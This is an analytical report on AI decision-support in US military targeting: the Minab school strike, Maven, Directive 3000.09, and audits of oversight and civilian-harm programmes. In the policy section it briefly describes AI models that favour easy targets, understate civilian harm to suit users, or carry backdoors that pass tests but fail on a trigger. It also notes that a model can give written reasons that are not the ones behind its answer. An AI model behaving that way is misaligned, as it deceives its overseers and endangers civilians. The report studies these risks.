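Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. An officer who believes that the software catches 90 per cent of such records will expect only one outdated record among those without an alert. If the software does not check for outdated records at all, all ten will be among them. Better image recognition would not correct the officer's mistaken belief about which checks the software performs. A plain notice that Maven did not check the age of the intelligence might have helped more.

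After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped at Minab, and that Maven did not previously do everything some of its users expected. But catching some anomalies doesn't show how many bad records the functions miss, so staff could repeat the mistake if they assume a target without a warning is safe to strike.

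### The unpublished investigation

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. Shalev reports that Cooper acknowledged in May the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But in July, President Trump said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon also delayed a related review of the intelligence.

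In mid-October 2026, the Pentagon still had not released its report, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing. A House bill would require it to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished.

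The report could help establish how much the people who approved the strike knew. The UN investigators concluded in September that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. They considered the attack a war crime, according to The Business Times' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Just Security, working from the preliminary findings, wrote that prosecutors would struggle to prove a war crime unless somebody had known the building was a school, and that a charge of dereliction of duty was more realistic. The analyst's remarks from 2019 show that someone in the American government knew the site had changed, but they don't show that anyone who approved the strike had read them.

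Investigators could also estimate how common such mistakes were. Minab attracted attention because so many children died, but an outdated record that led to a strike on an empty warehouse might never come to light. Investigators could draw a random sample of the first day's fixed targets and compare each record with satellite images from just before the war. If they checked 300 records and found none outdated, the true share would probably be below 1 per cent, which would still allow for several outdated records among 1,000 targets.

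### Whether speed leaves time to check

Faster targeting can protect an army's own forces. Pentagon planners wanted the first strikes on Iran to paralyse its military before it could respond, and a launcher destroyed in those strikes could not later fire on an American base. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, says AI is forcing commanders to make decisions much faster. A side that declined to use it might lose people as a result.

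Speed can also leave more time for checking. An analyst who no longer copies detections between programs can spend that time looking at photographs, and will make fewer copying errors. Experts cited in a Bloomberg report on revised American targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV, hope that automated comparisons with sites such as Google Maps will flag anomalies for people to review. Since public maps already reflected the change at Minab, such a comparison might have prevented the strike.

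Critics doubt that armed forces will use the time this way. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared the Pentagon's approach to sprinting with scissors. The officials in Bloomberg's investigation said the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets. The military had faster software, but its leaders wanted a very large number of strikes at short notice.

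Even if Centcom had used all the time it saved to check targets, that might not have been enough. If Maven saved ten people three hours each on a list of 1,000 targets, they could use those 30 hours to check 60 targets for half an hour each. Checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours. A team of ten could do this in 50 hours each, but the one remaining civilian-harm specialist would need more than twelve working weeks. Making lists faster therefore doesn't remove the need for reviewers, especially if the lists get longer as a result.

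The value of speed also depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may drive away while an analyst waits for another image, but a school building will still be there the next day. The United States chose when to attack, so its own plan set the deadline for reviewing the Minab site. Planners could have hit the buildings they had recently confirmed on the first day and left the others until someone had checked them. Waiting would have lost them some surprise, and the IRGC might have moved people or equipment out of a building that was military.

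Planners have to weigh the harm from delay against the harm from a mistaken strike. If bombing a full school is 1,000 times as bad as leaving one naval building standing for a day, the threshold rule requires planners to be about 99.9 per cent sure that the building is military. An old label that nobody had rechecked could not justify that confidence. But if a launcher is about to fire on a crowded barracks, delaying the strike to check the target could lead to more deaths than the check would prevent.

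## Rules for human oversight and audits of them

An officer who approves a target has the same legal duties whether an analyst or a computer proposed it. The Pentagon has added its own rules on weapons, AI and protecting civilians. In 2026, American auditors found that it had only partly carried out two plans for implementing such rules, and that it had let work on one of them decline in the year before the United States went to war with Iran.

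### What the law requires of a commander

The law of war imposes three main duties on an attacker. Distinction requires the attacker to aim only at fighters, military objects, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Additional Protocol I spells out these duties. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the basic duties as binding custom.

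None of the three duties mentions software, so a commander must work out what they require when software supplies the facts. For distinction, he needs to know what a label means. The label "naval facility" may mean that a program recognised the building this morning, or that an analyst typed the words ten years ago. For proportionality, he needs to know where the estimate of civilians came from and how wrong it could be. If the screen shows eight people and the true number is often three times the estimate, he has to consider that 24 might die. For precaution, he needs to know which checks nobody has done yet and whether there is time to do them.

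Much depends on what counts as "feasible". Software can make more checks feasible, because a planner who can compare a target with a current public map in a minute can hardly call that check impractical. But it can also produce more targets than the staff can check. An army that chose to attack a thousand buildings on the first day would have a weak excuse if it said its list was too long to verify in time. Lack of time would be a much better excuse for a battery under missile attack.

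Blanchard and Bruun see different legal problems with autonomous weapons and with software that advises officers. For an autonomous weapon, the question is whether its user can foresee and control what it will do. Officers who use advisory software may rely on it when they make the legal assessment itself, and end up passively approving what it recommends.

### A directive about weapons

The main American policy on machine decisions is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers must make sure users of these weapons keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any attack. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

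Whether software falls under the directive can depend on where it is installed. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that find possible targets and point them out to the operator. Image-recognition software that does this inside a missile launcher is therefore part of a weapon system, but the same software is an intelligence tool if it runs in a headquarters and adds a vehicle to a target list, even though the same missile may then be fired at that vehicle. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the directive does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

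The memo blames the mistaken assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person makes the final decision. It also lists possible failures besides wrong labels. A model might learn to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm, or underestimate civilian harm because its users want to attack. An enemy might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but fails when a certain trigger appears. Researchers have observed failures of these kinds in experiments, but the memo claims only that they could plausibly occur in military use.

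### Whether advice needs similar controls

The memo would extend the directive to AI that gives advice. One named person would be accountable for each attack that relied on AI to propose targets. Operators would carefully review every proposed target at each stage of the targeting cycle, and lawyers would have to review the software as they review a new weapon.

Blanchard and Bruun are less sure that autonomous weapons and AI systems that advise officers belong together. Weapons rules can limit in advance what a system may attack, where and for how long, and can require a switch that stops it. Such limits do little for an officer who has to decide whether to trust a list the system produced. He needs to be able to challenge, correct or ignore the output. Governments could add advisory systems to the existing United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks or adopt no special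 approach. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will.

One can reasonably argue that military AI needs no special rules. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every attack, and commanders answer for their orders whether bad information came from a program, a map or an informant. A rule for "AI" would also need a definition, which people would dispute for years, as they have with autonomous weapons. A broad definition would require the same paperwork for a spreadsheet of fuel deliveries as for a target list, while a narrow one would lead contractors to design systems that fall outside it.

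The weak point in this case is that command responsibility depends on what people knew. At Minab, each reviewer may have acted reasonably on a file that was wrong. A commander who never learns that his software confuses schools with barracks may be blameless each time, and the errors will continue. Existing law is probably strict enough about what must be verified, but it does not require anyone to measure the software's error rate or report it to the next user.

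This is a reason to make rules about evidence, and to apply them to particular uses of AI rather than to the technology itself. Any tool that proposes people or buildings for attack could be required to have a known error rate, while a tool that plans fuel deliveries would need one only if a shortage could lead to deaths.

### From approving to monitoring

American policy moved towards speed in 2026. In January the Pentagon issued a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR report published by KJZZ. He may be right about defence against incoming missiles, but his claim is much harder to believe when the target is a building that could still be struck a week later, and a department-wide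 preference for speed does not distinguish between the two cases.

The slogan has since changed. In October, Soldier Systems Daily (2026) published a department press release describing a Super Intelligence Office that supports Maven and aims for an "SI-First" military. Existing programmes continue under the new name.

In April, the Joint Staff revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish the revision. Bloomberg's reporters read the document, and NDTV carried their account. In a new chapter on the future, the Joint Staff expects a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI and says that commanders remain responsible whatever tool they use.

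If an officer has to approve each strike and turns away for three minutes to answer a telephone, no strike starts until she returns. If she only monitors the software, every strike it starts in those three minutes goes ahead. An overloaded reviewer therefore delays good strikes when her approval is required, but lets bad ones through when she is only monitoring.

It is unclear how much the doctrine changes. "Actions" might include sending a drone for another look, which is far less serious than firing. Directive 3000.09 would also apply to software that selected and attacked targets while an officer watched, because such software would be an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, but this describes current practice and the chapter is about the future.

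The directive may change too. In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions. At the time, there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" meant. An update that dealt only with weapons would not change how the policy treats Maven's target lists.

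Later decisions have been about building autonomous systems faster. On 30 September, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes the project's work as planning, investment and a quicker way to buy and field equipment. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had set the first deadlines.

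### Limits written by a supplier

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who may set limits. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose, but it also said that people stayed in charge of every decision. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about current practice than about who could change it.

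The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a good argument. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, so a supplier is poorly placed to decide how a country fights. But the supplier knows more than its customer about how the model fails, and the law the Pentagon relied on sets no standard of reliability. The contract also proved a weak safeguard, because Palantir could replace Claude in Maven with other firms' models. Anthropic's condition would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab either, because people approved it.

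### NATO and Britain

NATO's rules cover advice more clearly than the American directive does. Its 2021 AI strategy commits members to six principles for any military use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability includes being able to detect unintended behavior in a system and switch it off. In 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven, so the principles now apply to much the same product that American forces used in Iran. They don't specify how accurate a target list must be, and each member applies them in its own forces.

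Britain issued more detailed rules in 2024 in a defence ministry directive called *Dependable AI in Defence*. The directive covers AI throughout the ministry's work, including software that is not a weapon, and makes named senior officers responsible for how their organisations use AI.

Britain has done less to find out whom its strikes harmed. Recommendations published by the rights group Ceasefire for the armed forces include systems to track civilian harm and allegations, formal procedures for investigations, and greater use of public images and reports after strikes. Without such measures, an officer could follow every rule about AI and still not learn that the software had been wrong.

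### What auditors found about AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports 378 AI uses across the Pentagon. The department bases its approach to making them trustworthy on six tenets from a 2021 memo, which include testing and "real-time monitoring", and on a 2022 plan for carrying out those tenets.

GAO questioned ten officials about ten projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were still at an early stage. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use, and without such monitoring, distribution shift could go unnoticed until somebody was hurt.

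Ten projects are too few to represent all 378. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, three "don't know" answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The figures for the central office are more reliable because they are counts, not estimates from a sample. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

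Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised. GAO replied that enough staff would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster, because soldiers will use a system sooner if they have reason to trust it. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staff and on a charter for the council, but had not carried out either by 22 October.

Part of the trouble is that many of the Pentagon's most careful statements about AI are in documents that officers can set aside. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. Doctrine, including the April revision with its warnings about over-reliance, is official advice and is not binding in the way an instruction is.

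### The civilian-harm programmes

Binding rules have not been enough either. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties and to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In August 2022 the department adopted a plan of 133 actions under 11 objectives, due by the end of September 2025. The plan funded specialists who study where civilians are before a strike and help investigate afterwards who was killed. Nearly all of the plan's 166 posts were filled by October 2024, according to CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war.

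The DoD Inspector General (2026) judged in May that the department had made real progress up to February 2025 and then gone backwards. In February 2025, a senior policy official and the Secretary of the Army each proposed large cuts. Hegseth had announced no decision on them by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The steering committee, which had met seven times in two years, did not meet after December 2024. Specialists left or moved to other work, and one command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. The Army stopped paying for a shared data platform. The department did not fully meet any of the 11 objectives on time.

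The programme had problems before the cuts. The committee took until the end of 2024 to settle which offices were responsible for which actions, and it relied on the offices' own reports to track progress. The main finding describes the data platform as on track for first use in October 2025, but according to an appendix, users had found it unusable in tests. The Army may therefore have cancelled a tool that would have been late anyway. No one can say how many lives the programme saved. GAO recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set measures of the plan's effect, but the department declined.

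Under one unfinished action in the plan, the Joint Staff was to standardise the words that express certainty. It did so in doctrine, but the DoD Inspector General found no standard for how much confidence in the intelligence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the action never required one. Without such a standard, two commands could receive the same software flag with the same 80 per cent score, and one could attack while the other kept looking.

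The Pentagon disputes that it is breaking the law. Under Secretary Elbridge Colby wrote that it had appointed the official the statute requires and that the centre still had full-time staff. He rejected the call for a plan to ensure compliance. He expected a review of the policy to finish by the end of 2026. The evaluators answered that the official must also oversee a working policy, and they list all their recommendations as unresolved. Just Security points out that the department cannot abolish the centre or the policy without Congress, so both still exist in weakened form. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, have since written to Hegseth with colleagues to ask what he will do about the deficiencies.

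### Losing the record of mistakes

These cuts removed a check before the strike and a source of ground truth after it. A specialist who maps schools near a target may stop a bad attack. If the attack happens anyway, investigators compare the military's file with videos, witness accounts and hospital records, and other users can see from their findings which kind of record was wrong. The platform was meant to store such findings in one format so that staff in one command could learn from a mistake in another.

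On the day the evaluation came out, the commander of the war with Iran told Congress that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) noted that the abandoned database could have been used for this. The database alone would not have been enough, since somebody has to gather the evidence that goes into it. The admission is still serious, because a force that cannot confirm which buildings it hit by mistake cannot calculate the precision of the system that proposed them as targets.

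Cutting the number of investigators can lower the recorded error rate even when the software has not improved. In a hypothetical example, an army carries out 1,000 strikes, of which 50 hit the wrong target, and its investigators confirm 30 of the 50. The recorded error rate is 3 per cent. The army then cuts the team and triples its strikes. With the same software, 150 strikes hit the wrong target, but the smaller team confirms only 15, so the recorded rate falls to 0.5 per cent. A commander who saw only the two rates would conclude that the software now made errors one-sixth as often.

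### Which safeguard addresses which failure

Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Most proposals for strengthening that approval are versions of five safeguards. The evidence for these safeguards comes mainly from failures they might have prevented, and hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

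| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined scope | Use on tasks or in conditions nobody tested | The Air Force missile program, confident and wrong from a new angle | Users under pressure may ignore the limits |
| Operator certification | Trusting the software too much or too little | Cadets followed less bad advice than civilians, though training may not be the reason | Cannot help if the screen shows nothing to question |
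| Incident reports | Known faults that never reach other users | The Patriot timing error; the analyst's note on Minab | Covers only mistakes that somebody notices |
| Logs | Reviews that exist only on paper | The unresolved dispute over how officers in Gaza checked names | Records what people did, not whether the target was right |
| Independent checks | Several reviewers sharing one wrong record | Public images showed the changes at Minab | Takes staff and time |

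The case for independent checks is the strongest, because at Minab the correcting evidence existed and was easy to obtain. An independent check has to use different evidence. The April doctrine expresses the hope that AI will compare data from several platforms to corroborate information. This will help if one platform has a new photograph, but it will make matters worse if they all copied the same old label, because they will seem to corroborate it.

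A scope statement should also list what the software does not do, such as checking the age of the intelligence behind a target. Such a list would cost almost nothing, while certification is more expensive and has less evidence to support it. The Navy and the Army trained air-defence crews in quite different ways, and both shot down friendly or civilian aircraft.

The Pentagon already has a software policy that could serve as an example for logs. The policy took effect in September 2026 and treats code written by AI as "unverified input", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve any AI-written change to a function that affects safety, and teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. A similar rule for target lists would let investigators tell which model had proposed a building as a target, which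 matters when a supplier can replace the models within months. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to save their reasoning in readable form. This would help only if the written reasons were the ones that produced the answer, and a language model can write a convincing justification for a conclusion it reached in some other way.

Logs can also become a proxy for careful review. If inspectors count the minutes a reviewer spends on each file, reviewers will leave files open. Supervisors could instead slip a few known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, which would be harder to game. This would also show whether certified operators do better than others.

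The most direct check on the whole process would be to investigate a random sample of strikes, including those nobody has complained about. If a command sampled 50 strikes a month and spent 20 hours on each, it would need 1,000 hours of work a month, or about seven full-time investigators. If they found 30 wrong targets among the year's 600 cases, the true error rate would probably be between 3.5 and 7 per cent. The estimate would be too low if investigators could not get the evidence for some strikes, so they would have to report those cases separately. Centcom once had ten civilian-harm specialists, enough for seven to do this work and three to look at targets before a strike. Only one remained when the war began, which was too few to do either job properly.
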